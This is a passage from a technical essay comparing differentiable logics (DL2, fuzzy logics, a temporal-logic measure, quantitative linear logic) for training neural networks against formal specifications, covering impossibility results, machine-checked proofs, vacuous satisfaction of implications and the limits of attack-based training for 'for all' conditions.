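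Capucci and colleagues think that theorem is of little use, because in practice the loss is never exactly 0. They add that it doesn't explain why reducing the loss should bring a network closer to satisfying the formula. The first objection is too strong for a single input, because DL2's loss for a comparison is exactly 0 throughout the region where the comparison holds, and gradient descent can enter that region after a few steps. The objection is more convincing for a loss averaged over thousands of data points, where a few violations usually remain, and for equalities, which hold only at isolated values.

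The second objection concerns positive losses. Under the theorem, a positive loss means only that the formula is false. DL2's rules also limit how large the violations can be, but the limit depends on the shape of the formula. The loss of a conjunction is the sum of its violations, so a loss of 0.0001 means that no comparison fails by more than 0.0001. The loss of a disjunction is the product of its violations, so with k comparisons the smallest violation can be as large as the k-th root of the loss. If a disjunction has four comparisons, all four can fail by 0.1 and still give a loss of 0.0001, although each violation is a thousand times larger than the same loss would allow in a conjunction.

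### Equivalent formulas with different losses

"A ∧ A" means the same as "A", but DL2 gives it twice the loss. If A has a loss of 0.05, "A ∧ A" has 0.1 and "A ∨ A" has 0.0025. Longer formulas behave similarly. "A ∧ (B ∨ C)" is equivalent to "(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C)", but if the three parts have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, DL2 gives

0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16 for the first version

(0.1 + 0.2) × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.12 for the second

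This is consistent with DL2's theorem, because the losses of equivalent formulas still reach 0 together. But it affects training, because a requirement that appears twice in a specification contributes twice as much to the gradient. The semantic loss avoids this problem, but only for statements about labels.

Designers of differentiable logics have therefore looked for connectives that obey the usual laws of logic and give useful gradients. Discussion has centered on three properties. Here, a∘b denotes the value of "A ∧ B" when A and B have the values a and b.

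- Idempotence: a∘a = a, so repeating a requirement changes nothing.
- Associativity: (a∘b)∘c = a∘(b∘c), so the placing of brackets in a long conjunction doesn't matter.
- Shadow-lifting: improving any one part of a conjunction improves the value of the whole.

The maximum of the losses is idempotent and associative. It is not shadow-lifting because, if A has a loss of 0.2 and B has 0.1, improving B leaves the maximum at 0.2. DL2's sum is associative and shadow-lifting but not idempotent.

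### Why no connective has all three properties

Suppose that ∘ is idempotent, associative, and strictly increasing in each argument. Take any two values a < b and let m = a∘b.

1. Since a < b, strict increase gives a∘a < a∘b. By idempotence the left side is a, so a < m.
2. By associativity and idempotence, a∘m = a∘(a∘b) = (a∘a)∘b = a∘b = m.
3. Since a < m, strict increase gives a∘m < m∘m. By idempotence the right side is m, so a∘m < m.

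The last two steps contradict each other, so no such operation exists. The argument uses no calculus and works whether higher or lower values mean "true".

Varnai and Dimarogonas, who introduced shadow-lifting in 2020, proved a similar theorem. As Flinkow and colleagues state it, no binary operation on the real numbers is idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting. The two theorems differ in their exact definitions of shadow-lifting. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, follow the original and define it through partial derivatives. When all parts of a conjunction have the same nonzero value, the partial derivative of the whole with respect to each part must be positive. This imposes no condition where the parts have different values, so it is weaker than requiring positive partial derivatives everywhere.

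The weaker combination is also impossible if ∘ is differentiable at these points. Let u and v be the derivatives of ∘ with respect to its first and second arguments at (p, p). Differentiating x∘x = x gives u + v = 1. Associativity and idempotence give p∘(p∘x) = p∘x, and differentiating this at x = p gives v² = v. Since v is positive, v = 1. The same argument on the other side gives u = 1, so u + v = 2, which contradicts u + v = 1.

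The distinction matters for the temporal-logic measure, which Varnai and Dimarogonas designed to be shadow-lifting. In the property 2 example, two of its derivatives had the wrong sign, which the definition permits because the parts had unequal values there. Flinkow and colleagues describe a shadow-lifting function as differentiable and strictly increasing in each argument. Their comparison lists the measure as shadow-lifting, although it does not meet that description.

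### What each logic gives up

These logics are hard to compare because each was introduced with its own notation, its own scale and often its own set of connectives. Ślusarz and colleagues addressed this with their Logic of Differentiable Logics, which has a single syntax for formulas and treats each differentiable logic as a different rule for assigning numbers to that syntax, so one can ask the same question about all of them. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* builds on this syntax and reports the following properties for "and", and the soundness of the whole logic.

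| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no |
| Yager | no | yes | no | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | yes, without negation |
| Temporal-logic measure | yes | no | yes | yes, without negation |

Soundness here means that a formula with the value reserved for "true" is true, and a formula with the value reserved for "false" is false. The impossibility result shows that no logic can have all of the first three properties. Łukasiewicz's and Yager's logics lack two of them and are also unsound.

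The temporal-logic measure, on which higher values are better, shows the practical effect of losing associativity. Suppose A has the value −0.2, B has the value −0.1, and ν = 1.

| Way of combining A, A and B | Value |
|---|---|
| (A ∧ A) ∧ B | −0.170 |
| A ∧ (A ∧ B) | −0.187 |
| all three in a single conjunction | −0.182 |

Since the measure is idempotent, A ∧ A has the same value as A, so the first row is also the value of A ∧ B. But adding another copy of A directly to that conjunction lowers the value from −0.170 to −0.182. Idempotence applies only when all the parts are equal, so without associativity, repetition can still change the value of a longer formula. Affeldt and colleagues say idempotence is appealing because it prevents duplicates from swaying training, which the measure only partly achieves in this example.

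### What the machine-checked proofs add

The entries in the comparison depend on many small calculations, and some published versions contained gaps. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* therefore gives the definitions and proofs in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. The paper reports finding and fixing errors in the literature. It has two main new results. The first is a proof that the temporal-logic measure is sound for formulas without negation; the measure's inventors had given no soundness statement. The second supplies the missing parts of earlier proofs of shadow-lifting.

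The restriction to formulas without negation reflects two problems from the previous section. DL2 doesn't define negation as an operation on values, and a signed scale gives a statement and its negation the same value at a tie.

In 2026, Affeldt and colleagues extended the formalisation, proving in Rocq that the measure's "and" converges to the minimum as ν grows. In the limit it remains idempotent, becomes associative and loses shadow-lifting, as the impossibility result requires. To handle the derivatives, they had to formalise a general version of L'Hôpital's rule, which evaluates limits of the form 0/0. They machine-checked only the positive results on shadow-lifting, and where a logic lacks the property, they disproved it on paper.

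The 2026 paper also separates two kinds of "and" that earlier comparisons had merged. In its version of DL2, one "and" takes the worse of the two values and is idempotent, while the other adds them and is shadow-lifting. The same logic can contain both, as long as whoever writes a specification chooses which to use. The paper sets out laws connecting these operations with "or" and implication, and shows that the extended DL2 satisfies the basic set. For Gödel and product logic, it uses the same all-or-nothing negation as Flinkow and colleagues, under which a double negation no longer cancels (0.3 becomes 0 and then 1). One sentence in the paper attributes the cancellation law to all four fuzzy logics, but the paper's own definitions rule it out for these two. The paper concludes that none of the logics it studies has every desirable property.

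### Quantitative linear logic

Two papers from May 2026 keep associativity and shadow-lifting but give up idempotence by an amount the user can control. Capucci and colleagues develop the theory of quantitative linear logic, and Flinkow and colleagues use it for training. The papers share two authors. One of them, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, also co-wrote both formalisation papers, so these comparisons do not come from independent groups.

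Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, treats assumptions as resources. An ordinary proof may use an assumption many times or ignore it, but a linear proof must account for each use. So "A and A" can differ from "A", just as two coins differ from one. Linear logic has two versions of "and", one for combining independent resources and one for combining statements that share the same resources. Linear logic suits losses because counting a loss twice generally changes the total.

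The scale runs from −∞ for "completely true" to +∞ for "completely false". A comparison t ≤ t′ has the signed loss t − t′, and negation reverses the sign. The main connectives, with a and b as the losses of A and B, are:

A ∧ B: (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

A ∨ B: −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

Here log is the natural logarithm and p is the hardness. The functions are smooth versions of the maximum and minimum, and the first is already used in machine learning as log-sum-exp. (One equation in Capucci and colleagues' paper swaps the symbols for the two operations, but the paper's table and code agree with the version above.) The second "and" of linear logic is ordinary addition, as is DL2's "and".

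Flinkow and colleagues call the principle behind this choice naturality. Losses such as cross-entropy add up when they come from independent sources. Flinkow and colleagues argue that a logical loss in the same training objective should use connectives that already make sense for such quantities. Addition also distributes over the smooth "and", because adding a constant to every input raises the result by the same constant.

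The claimed properties follow from the formula. Both ways of placing brackets in a conjunction of three parts give (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb) + e^(pc)), so "and" is associative. Its derivative with respect to a is

e^(pa) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb))

which is always positive, so the operation is strictly increasing. The derivatives with respect to all parts add up to 1, and the part with the largest violation receives the largest share. Since the operation is associative and strictly increasing, it can't be idempotent, and indeed

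A ∧ A: (1/p) · log(2e^(pa)) = a + (log 2)/p

Repeating a requirement raises its loss by 0.14 at p = 5 and by 0.014 at p = 50. Under DL2, repeating a requirement doubles its loss.

The same calculation limits the error for n parts. Let M be the largest of their losses. The sum of the exponentials is at least e^(pM) and at most n · e^(pM). Taking logarithms and dividing by p gives

M ≤ smooth "and" ≤ M + (log n)/p

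For "or", let m be the smallest loss. The mirror-image argument gives

m − (log n)/p ≤ smooth "or" ≤ m

Equivalent formulas can still have different losses. If A, B and C all have a loss of 0 and p = 1, then "A ∧ (B ∨ C)" has a loss of 0.405 and "(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C)" has a loss of 0. As p grows, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/p.

### Property 2 at different hardness

Property 2 is false at the example input because all four of its comparisons fail, by 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. The table shows the smooth "or" applied to these margins. Its last four columns give the derivative of the loss with respect to the weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right margins.

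| p | Loss | WL | WR | SL | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.239 | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.262 | 0.226 |
| 5 | −0.143 | 0.180 | 0.382 | 0.297 | 0.140 |
| 50 | 0.048 | 0.0005 | 0.924 | 0.076 | 0.00004 |
| limit (minimum) | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a loss of 0 or less counts as "true", the formula appears satisfied at p = 5, although every comparison is false. The sign is correct only when p exceeds about 11.9. Someone who knew only that the smallest violation was 0.05 would need p above about 28 to be certain of the sign, because (log 4)/p must be below 0.05.

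The wrong sign does not stop training. At p = 5 all four derivatives are positive and add up to 1, so gradient descent continues to reduce the violations, mostly the one for weak right. This is an improvement on DL2, whose largest derivative at this input was 0.005, and on the temporal-logic measure, which had two negative derivatives. The wrong sign matters when someone uses the value to judge the network or to decide when to stop training.

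### Cautious "and", lenient "or"

The smooth "or" is lenient because every alternative lowers the loss, even one that fails, so four near misses together can count as a success. The smooth "and" is too strict. Every part raises the loss, even one that holds, so a conjunction can count as violated when all its parts are true.

For example, suppose the correct class of an MNIST image leads each of its nine rivals by 0.1. Each comparison has a loss of −0.1, but at p = 5 the conjunction has a loss of −0.1 + (log 9)/5 = 0.34. If the leads are all equal, they must reach 0.44 before the loss falls to 0. Training with a threshold of 0 therefore requires a margin that is not part of the formula.

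In Flinkow and colleagues' formula for classification robustness, the comparison of the correct class c with itself has a loss of 0, which adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum:

(1/p) · log(1 + Σ e^(p(f(x)_k − f(x)_c))), with k running over the other classes

The logarithm of a number above 1 is positive, so at any finite p this loss stays above 0 however large the lead is. Capucci and colleagues criticised DL2's theorem because training never reaches its threshold, but by construction this loss cannot reach its threshold either. At p = 1 the loss is exactly the cross-entropy of the network at x, so minimising its maximum over the perturbation ball is standard adversarial training. Other values of p rescale the scores before and after. Naturality makes it unsurprising that quantitative linear logic matches an existing method for this specification, but the match also means that good results on classification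 robustness are partly results about adversarial training.

When a formula combines both connectives, its smooth loss can err in either direction, but only by a bounded amount. The Fashion-MNIST specification for footwear was a conjunction of six disjunctions with three comparisons each. Its smooth loss can fall below the value computed with exact maxima and minima by at most (log 3)/p and exceed it by at most (log 6)/p. At p = 5, ties aside, a loss below −0.22 proves that the formula holds at that input, and a loss above 0.36 proves that it fails. Between these values, the formula may hold or fail.

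The translation is sound at a threshold of −0.22 and complete at 0.36, but the bounds provide no single threshold at which it is both. DL2 is both at 0. Increasing p closes the gap in quantitative linear logic, but in the property 2 example, one comparison already receives 92% of the gradient at p = 50. A user therefore has to choose between a loss that closely follows the formula and one that gives every part of the formula enough gradient to affect training.

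### What the adequacy theorem proves

Capucci and colleagues claim the first quantitative adequacy theorem for a differentiable logic. The theorem connects the loss with proofs rather than with ordinary truth. In their system, each proof has a validity between 0 and ∞, and a statement's provability is the highest validity among its proofs. They compare provability to an exchange rate because it measures how much of one resource another can buy.

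To apply this to a network, they fix one input x and treat each output as a basic proposition. The proposition for output i has validity e^(−f(x)_i), and its negation has validity e^(f(x)_i). They add these numbers to the system as axioms, along with similar ones for the data point's labels.

Property 2 shows how a proof then produces a number. "Clear of conflict" scores 0.30 and "weak right" scores 0.25. The comparison between them combines the first proposition with the negation of the second, and its validity is the product

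e^(−0.30) × e^(0.25) = 0.741 × 1.284 = 0.951

The other three comparisons have validities of 0.819, 0.905 and 0.779. At p = 1, the rule for "or" adds the validities of its alternatives, which gives 3.454. The negative logarithm of 3.454 is −1.239, the loss in the first row of the table above. This sum also shows the leniency, because a single comparison is true when its validity is at least 1, yet the validities of four false comparisons add up to well over 1.

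The theorem states that this agreement always occurs. Capucci and colleagues define a network's degree of satisfaction of a formula at x as e^(−loss), and prove that

e^(−loss) = provability of the formula from the network's outputs at x

for every hardness p. The formulas it covers are those that one can build from the outputs and labels with the logic's connectives. The input x is fixed. A finite "for all", such as "for every class", is acceptable because it abbreviates a long conjunction, but "for all x in the ball" is not. An attack has to choose x outside the logic.

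This result is substantive because the loss comes from arithmetic on the network's outputs and provability comes from a search over proofs, so the two could have differed. Capucci and colleagues also prove cut elimination, which means that any proof using an intermediate lemma has a counterpart without it whose validity is at least as high. The logic is therefore consistent, and a finite search can find the best proof. They report that Janis Bailitis and co-authors have since formalised the logic, including this argument, in Rocq.

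The theorem is weaker as a statement about networks. Satisfaction is defined as e^(−loss), so a lower loss means greater satisfaction by definition, which can't explain why training with the loss makes the original formula true. Capucci and colleagues also derive a yes-or-no version, in which the network satisfies the formula exactly when its provability is above 0. But e^(−loss) is above 0 for every finite loss, so a network that violates a comparison by 10 still counts as satisfying the formula, with a provability of about 0.00005.

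A more useful cut-off is a provability of 1, which corresponds to a loss of 0. Flinkow and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinite hardness, where the connectives become the maximum and minimum, the loss is at most 0 exactly when the formula is true. Because they count 0 as true, a statement and its negation are both true when the loss is exactly 0. The theorem does not apply for finite p, as property 2 at p = 5 shows.

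Flinkow and colleagues say the biggest theoretical limitation of their work is the lack of rigorous bounds between the loss after training and the yes-or-no formula. The limits based on (log n)/p provide such a bound at a single input. To guarantee the property for the network, the same conclusion must hold at every point of the region, including points not tested by the attack.

### Whether satisfaction should be a matter of degree

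Capucci and colleagues conclude more generally that the verification of machine learning models should rest on a quantitative logic. They argue that a yes-or-no notion of satisfaction can never match a loss that takes a continuous range of values. It also puts nearly identical networks in opposite categories. If standard robustness allows an output change of 0.1, a network whose output changes by 0.0999 satisfies it, while one with a change of 0.1001 violates it. In a quantitative logic, their degrees of satisfaction are 1.0001 and 0.9999. Engineers often choose a limit such as 0.1 by convention, so it is reasonable to treat the two networks almost alike.

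However, the degree depends on choices unrelated to the network's behaviour. A comparison that fails by 0.05 has a degree of 0.95. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every decision unchanged but lowers the degree to 0.61. The degree also depends on the hardness. For the same network and input, the degree of property 2 is 1.15 at p = 5 and 0.95 at p = 50, on opposite sides of 1. An engineer can interpret a degree only after someone has fixed the units and the hardness, and those choices are at least as arbitrary as the choice of limit.

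Some proofs also require a property to hold exactly, because even a small violation can invalidate them. In the proof that the car stays on a road 6 metres wide, the controller must keep a certain quantity below 1.25. Suppose it exceeds this limit by 0.01 at one step. The car may then be up to 3.01 metres from the centre, which is only 0.01 metres past the edge of the road. But the next reading may be 3.26 metres, and the specification only covers readings up to 3.25. From then on, the specification places no requirement on the controller, so the proof no longer guarantees anything about the car's position. A quantitative proof could perhaps track such errors from step to step, but it would need a specification that still applies beyond this range.

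One can measure how badly a formula is violated and still treat the formula as either true or false. For a comparison, the signed difference t − t′ measures how far it is from holding. Capucci and colleagues come close to this position when they suggest using the smooth version for training and the exact one for testing. To compare logics after training, Flinkow and colleagues multiply a network's accuracy by its verified satisfaction, which gives an image no more credit for a near miss than for a large violation.

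## Conditions and "for all": which inputs the loss looks at

The losses in the previous two sections apply to one input at a time. A specification of the form ∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) covers a whole set of inputs, so training also needs a way to handle "if" and "for all". How to handle "if" depends on the condition P. Changing the network's weights cannot affect whether P holds if P depends only on the input, but if P also depends on the network's output, training can change whether it holds, which may defeat the purpose of the specification.

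### Turning an input condition into a search region

DL2 rewrites P ⇒ Q as ¬P ∨ Q, so the loss of the implication is L(¬P) · L(Q). This works badly for robustness. For an MNIST image and ε = 0.1, ¬P means that at least one pixel lies outside its bounds, which is a disjunction of 1,568 comparisons, two for each pixel. At the centre of the ball every comparison fails by 0.1, so L(¬P) is 10⁻¹⁵⁶⁸. Standard floating-point numbers cannot represent positive values much below 10⁻³²⁴, so the computer rounds the product to zero whatever the network returns.

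Since the weights have no influence on P, the loss can leave it out. P then only determines where to look for violations:

minimise over w: max { L(Q(f(x))) : P(x) }

Vehicle's compiler makes this separation automatically. As Daggitt and colleagues describe, it turns a specification's constraints on the quantified variables into the range of inputs to sample, and its constraints on the network into the loss. In the specification for the car in a cross-wind, the limits of 3.25 metres on the readings define the range, and only the limit of 1.25 contributes to the loss.

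In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues give explicit rules for building the region from the formula.

| Condition | Region |
|---|---|
| l ≤ xᵢ ≤ u | a box with these bounds on coordinate i and default bounds on the others |
| A ∧ B | the intersection of the two regions |
| A ∨ B | the union of the two regions |
| ¬A | everything outside the region of A |
| a condition that no input meets | the empty set |

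The default bounds usually come from the data. The intersection of two overlapping boxes is a box. In each coordinate, its lower bound is the larger of the two lower bounds and its upper bound is the smaller of the two upper bounds. Unions and complements generally are not boxes. If x ranges from 0 to 1, the condition ¬(0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.7) leaves two separate intervals. An attack can search each piece and keep the highest loss, but the number of pieces can grow quickly. Ten conditions with two alternatives each, joined by "and", can produce 1,024 boxes. The framework's implementation stores only one lower and one upper bound per coordinate for each data point, so a user would have to split a condition that needs more than one box.

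Some conditions do not correspond to any finite number of boxes. The drone controller in the same study should keep a glider on the line y = −x, where x is the horizontal position and y the height, both in metres. One requirement applies when the glider is at least 2 metres above the line:

y ≥ 2 − x

This condition describes a half-space, the part of the input space on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is slanted, so the lower limit on y changes with x. Flinkow and colleagues replace the x on the right with x₀, a data point's position, which makes the limit constant. If x₀ = 10, the condition becomes y ≥ −8. But the formula as printed puts no new bound on x itself, so x can take any value from 0.48 to 41.71. The resulting box leaves out a glider at (30, −20), which is 10 metres above the line, and includes one at (1, −8), which is 7 metres below it. The output condition requires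 the controller to pitch the glider down, which is the wrong response at the second point. Holding x at x₀ would remove this error, but each search would then cover only a thin slice of the original region.

The obstacle is the choice of boxes rather than the use of gradients, because an attack could search the half-space directly. When x + y is less than 2, adding half of the shortfall to each coordinate gives the nearest point with x + y ≥ 2. At (1, −8) the sum is −7, so the shortfall is 9 and the nearest point is (5.5, −3.5). PGD could use this rule in place of clipping, although also respecting the ordinary bounds would take some extra work.

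An input condition can also be empty by accident. Another drone requirement applies when the glider is "moving fast", which the paper defines as a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second. But the paper's table gives a range of 0.97 to 3.49 for that velocity. No input in that range meets the printed condition, so every network satisfies the requirement and training has no violations to correct. The condition is probably a misprint, because the ordinarily trained network violated the requirement on every random sample, which could not happen if the condition were empty.

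### Satisfying an implication by making its condition false

Confidence-based robustness requires that if the network is confident about an input, it must give nearby inputs the same class. The condition depends on the network's output, so it cannot be replaced by a fixed region of inputs. If the network's confidence never reaches the threshold, the requirement is vacuously true everywhere, but the network is no more stable. Similarly, a bank could satisfy "every rejected applicant has some way of being accepted" by accepting everyone.

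Gradient descent can move towards this outcome even when nobody intends it. Let a be the truth value of the condition, or premise, and b that of the conclusion. In product logic, as Ślusarz and colleagues define it, the implication has the value

1 − a + ab

At a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the value is 0.58. The derivative with respect to a is −1 + b = −0.7, and the derivative with respect to b is a = 0.6. Training to raise the value therefore lowers the premise faster than it raises the conclusion. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives a = 0.53 and b = 0.36. The derivatives are then −0.64 and 0.53, so the premise still changes faster.

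If training could adjust a and b directly in very small steps, a² − (1 − b)² would stay constant. It starts at 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13, so the premise reaches 0 when b is about 0.64. The implication is then completely true, although the conclusion is only moderately true. The premise reaches 0 before the conclusion reaches 1 if a + b starts below 1, and the order is reversed if it starts above 1. In a real network, a and b depend on the same weights, so the path is less regular, but a + b will often start small in an untrained network.

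Other fuzzy implications distribute the gradient differently. The table shows five of them at the same values.

| Implication | Value | Derivative for the premise | Derivative for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − a + ab | 0.58 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| max(1 − a, b) | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| min(1 − a + b, 1) | 0.7 | −1 | 1 |
| b/a if a > b, otherwise 1 | 0.5 | −0.83 | 1.67 |
| b if a > b, otherwise 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

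At this point, training with the second only lowers the premise, while training with the last only raises the conclusion. The last three are constant wherever the premise is no truer than the conclusion, so at a = b = 0.3 they count the implication as completely true and give no gradient. In their 2026 paper on quantitative linear logic, Flinkow and colleagues name this as a weakness of the fuzzy implications they tested. It does not affect 1 − a + ab, whose derivatives at a = 0.3 and b = 0.6 are −0.4 with respect to a and 0.3 with respect to b.

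Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen analysed fuzzy implications and found a strong imbalance between the gradients for the premise and those for the conclusion. Lowering the premise is sometimes correct. Under the rule "ravens are black", evidence that an object is white should lower the network's confidence that it is a raven. But most objects are not ravens, so most examples in a dataset lower the premise and only a few raise the conclusion. In 1 − a + ab, the derivative with respect to the conclusion is a, the truth value of the premise, so the rule has little effect on the predicted colour when the network has low confidence that the object is a raven.

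They proposed a new family, called sigmoidal implications, to reduce the imbalance. They also tested fuzzy logics in semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training examples have labels. The largest improvements came from unusual combinations of operators that no longer obey the usual laws of logic. Users therefore face a similar choice between those laws and a well-directed gradient for "if" as for "and".

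*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem. Its example removes the labels from all images of the digit 6 and gives the network the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 after a half turn. The network still has labelled 9s, so it could in principle learn to recognise a 6 by turning the image. Existing methods tended to satisfy the rule by making the network less likely to classify a turned 6 as a 9, so it did not learn to recognise 6s.

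Their remedy attaches an extra variable to each logical connective and adjusts these variables during training. Each variable represents how the network satisfies that part of the constraint. They also express the logical constraint as a loss on a probability distribution, so that it fits better with the ordinary training loss. They report that the method generalised better and satisfied the constraints more often than the methods they compared it with.

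Translating the formula more faithfully cannot settle the matter, because an implication with a false premise is true. Developers who want the premise to hold sometimes can add this as a separate requirement, for example by requiring high confidence on certain labelled images, or at least measure how often the premise holds. If a network satisfies confidence-based robustness on 99% of inputs but is confident on only 2% of them, the 99% is weak evidence of stability.

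### A supremum, an average or an attack

The supremum of the loss over the region is the exact counterpart of "for all x". It is the highest value the loss takes there, or the limit its values approach if there is no highest one. If the loss is at most 0 exactly when Q holds, then its supremum is at most 0 exactly when Q holds everywhere in the region. Computing the supremum is as hard as verification, so training uses something easier to compute.

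Averaging the loss over random samples is the simplest substitute, but it can miss small violations. Suppose a network violates the output condition on one millionth of the region. The chance that at least one of 100 independent samples lands there is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

so about one batch in 10,000 contains a violation. Reaching a 95% chance of seeing one takes about three million samples. Even an exact average would hardly register the problem, since a violation of size 1 on that part of the region adds only 0.000001 to it.

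When there are many inputs, part of a region can fill only a millionth of its volume and still be wide in every direction. With 20 inputs, a box half as wide as the full box in every direction fills 1/2²⁰ of the volume, slightly less than a millionth. With 784 pixels, the share is about 10⁻²³⁶.

Averaging a signed loss can also hide violations, because good inputs cancel bad ones. If the loss is −1 on 99% of the region and 5 on the remaining 1%, the average is −0.94, so the property appears to hold comfortably. Cutting the loss off at 0, as DL2 does, prevents this cancellation and gives an average of 0.05.

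An attack avoids the dilution by following the gradient to a bad input and training on that one. If it ends at x*, then

L(Q(f(x*))) ≤ supremum of the loss over the region

because x* is one of the points the supremum covers. A positive loss at x* therefore disproves the specification, but a loss of 0 shows only that this search found nothing. Proven bounds from above require other methods, which belong to certified training and verification. More steps and more starting points can raise the attack's result but never turn it into such a bound. For the MNIST experiment in their 2025 study, Flinkow and colleagues used 20 steps from each of 30 random starting points, or 600 steps per search, and for the drone 50 steps from each of 80.

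The usual training objective averages the attack's results over the data points, but a specification that requires robustness around every data point calls for a maximum over them too. With an average, large violations can remain at a few points if the violations at the others are small. Conditions such as property 2 of ACAS Xu do not depend on a data point, so the region is the same every time, and repeating the search for each example only adds starting points.

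### Why a flat loss blinds the attack

A loss that is 0 whenever the condition holds seems sensible for training, since there is nothing left to correct, but it can stall the attack. The attack usually starts at an input where the condition holds and searches for one where it fails. If the loss is 0 all around the starting input, the gradient is 0 too, and the attack doesn't move.

For example, suppose a network has ten inputs between 0 and 1 and returns 1.2 times their average, and the specification requires an output of at most 1. The output exceeds 1 when the average is above 0.833, which is true of only about one in 22,000 random points. DL2's loss, max(f(x) − 1, 0), is flat everywhere else, so an attack succeeds only if it starts at a violating point. With 80 random starting points, the chance of this is less than half a percent. The signed loss f(x) − 1 has the same slope everywhere,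 so an attack from any starting point reaches the corner where all inputs are 1 and the output is 1.2.

DL2 avoids this problem if the attack minimises the loss of the negated condition, here max(1 − f(x), 0), as described for property 2. The negated loss has a slope exactly where the original is flat. It becomes flat once the attack finds a violation, so it leads to some violation but not to the worst one. The signed loss leads the attack to a violation and then towards the worst one. The attack and the weight update need not use the same loss, so an attack could search with the signed loss while the weights learn from the version cut off at 0.

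Experiments by Flinkow and colleagues on quantitative linear logic (QLL) suggest that blind attacks occur in practice. The table gives some of their MNIST results, averaged over five training runs. The column for violations proved is 100% minus the percentages of verified and undecided cases.

| Requirement and logic | No violation found by attack | Verified | Violation proved | Undecided after 30 seconds |
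|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness, ε = 0.1: DL2 | 100.0% | 24.2% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| The same: temporal-logic measure | 100.0% | 93.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| The same: QLL | 100.0% | 93.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Classification robustness, ε = 0.2: Gödel | 94.7% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| The same: temporal-logic measure | 68.5% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| The same: QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 24.0% | 30.0% |

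The attack found no violations of strong classification robustness in the network trained with DL2, but the verifier found violations around nearly half of the images it checked. The requirement is a single comparison, so the three logics differ here only in whether they cut the loss off at 0. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the two signed logics did better partly because they lack zero gradients and partly because their values cover a wider range.

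The comparison cannot show that better attacks caused the improvement, because a signed loss also keeps raising the correct score after it passes the threshold. The resulting safety margin would make verification easier even if the attack were no better. The attack on the baseline network, which has no associated logic, used the QLL loss. This suggests that the other networks were attacked with the losses they were trained on. If so, a flat loss would inflate the security score as well as weaken the training. Attacking every network with the same signed loss would separate these two effects.

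Attacks can also fail for reasons other than flatness. The temporal-logic measure uses a signed scale, but the attack still missed most of the classification robustness violations that the verifier found. The measure's gradient can point the wrong way when there are several comparisons, as in the property 2 example.

### "There exists"

A "there exists an x" condition uses the infimum, the lowest loss in the region, instead of the supremum. For example, an engineer might require that an ACAS Xu network advise "strong left" for at least one input, to rule out a network that never gives this advice. Training searches for the input that comes closest to meeting the condition, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that input.

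Finding one input that meets the condition proves a "there exists" statement, just as finding one violation disproves a "for all" statement. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove or disprove either. Flat losses do less harm with "there exists" statements, because the search can stop as soon as the loss reaches 0.

Combining the two is much harder. The bank's requirement that every rejected applicant have some modest change that leads to acceptance corresponds to

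supremum over x of (infimum over x′ of the loss)

The inner search may miss a change that would work, which makes its result too high, and the outer search may miss the applicant with the worst prospects, which makes its result too low, so the final number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. The nested search also takes far more computation. If each search takes 20 steps, checking one starting point takes 400 inner steps instead of 20.

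The order of the searches also matters. Suppose one change gets only applicant A accepted and another gets only applicant B accepted. Then "for all x there exists x′" is true because each applicant has a change that works, but "there exists x′ such that for all x" is false because no single change works for both. An algorithm that alternates between adjusting x and x′ may not preserve this difference.

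One way to avoid the nested search is to train a second function g that proposes a change for each applicant. The requirement becomes

∀x. rejected(f(x)) ⇒ (g(x) is a modest change to x ∧ accepted(f(g(x))))

If this formula holds, so does the original. It is a plain "for all" statement, so an ordinary attack applies, and a verifier that handles several networks could check it if g is itself a network. A failure would show only that g proposed a bad change; a good one might still exist. The premise still depends on f, so an f that accepts everyone still satisfies the formula.

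Daggitt and colleagues state that Vehicle can turn any well-typed specification into a loss if the chosen logic supports it, but that it reports an error if a user tries to verify a specification that alternates between "for all" and "there exists". A user can therefore train for a requirement that Vehicle cannot check afterwards.

### Statements about two inputs

Monotonicity, global robustness and individual fairness all quantify over pairs of inputs. Their conditions usually concern only the inputs, so they too should define a region to search instead of becoming part of the loss. If the two inputs are sampled separately, almost every pair will satisfy global robustness vacuously, because the inputs will be too far apart to meet its condition. With 20 coordinates between 0 and 1, the chance that two random points differ by at most 0.1 in every coordinate is 0.19²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.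 Sampling x first and then a difference d within the limits guarantees that every pair meets the condition. For fairness with respect to a yes-or-no attribute, it is enough to evaluate the network with both values and search over the remaining coordinates.

The loss for global robustness contains the distance between f(x) and f(x + d). At d = 0 this distance is 0, its lowest possible value, so common software returns a gradient of 0 and an attack that starts there does not move. The same happens with standard robustness if the attack starts exactly at the data point. Starting from a small random difference avoids the problem. Monotonicity does not have this problem, because its loss f(x) − f(x′) can be positive or negative and normally has a nonzero gradient even when the two inputs coincide.

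### Defining the quantifiers inside the logic

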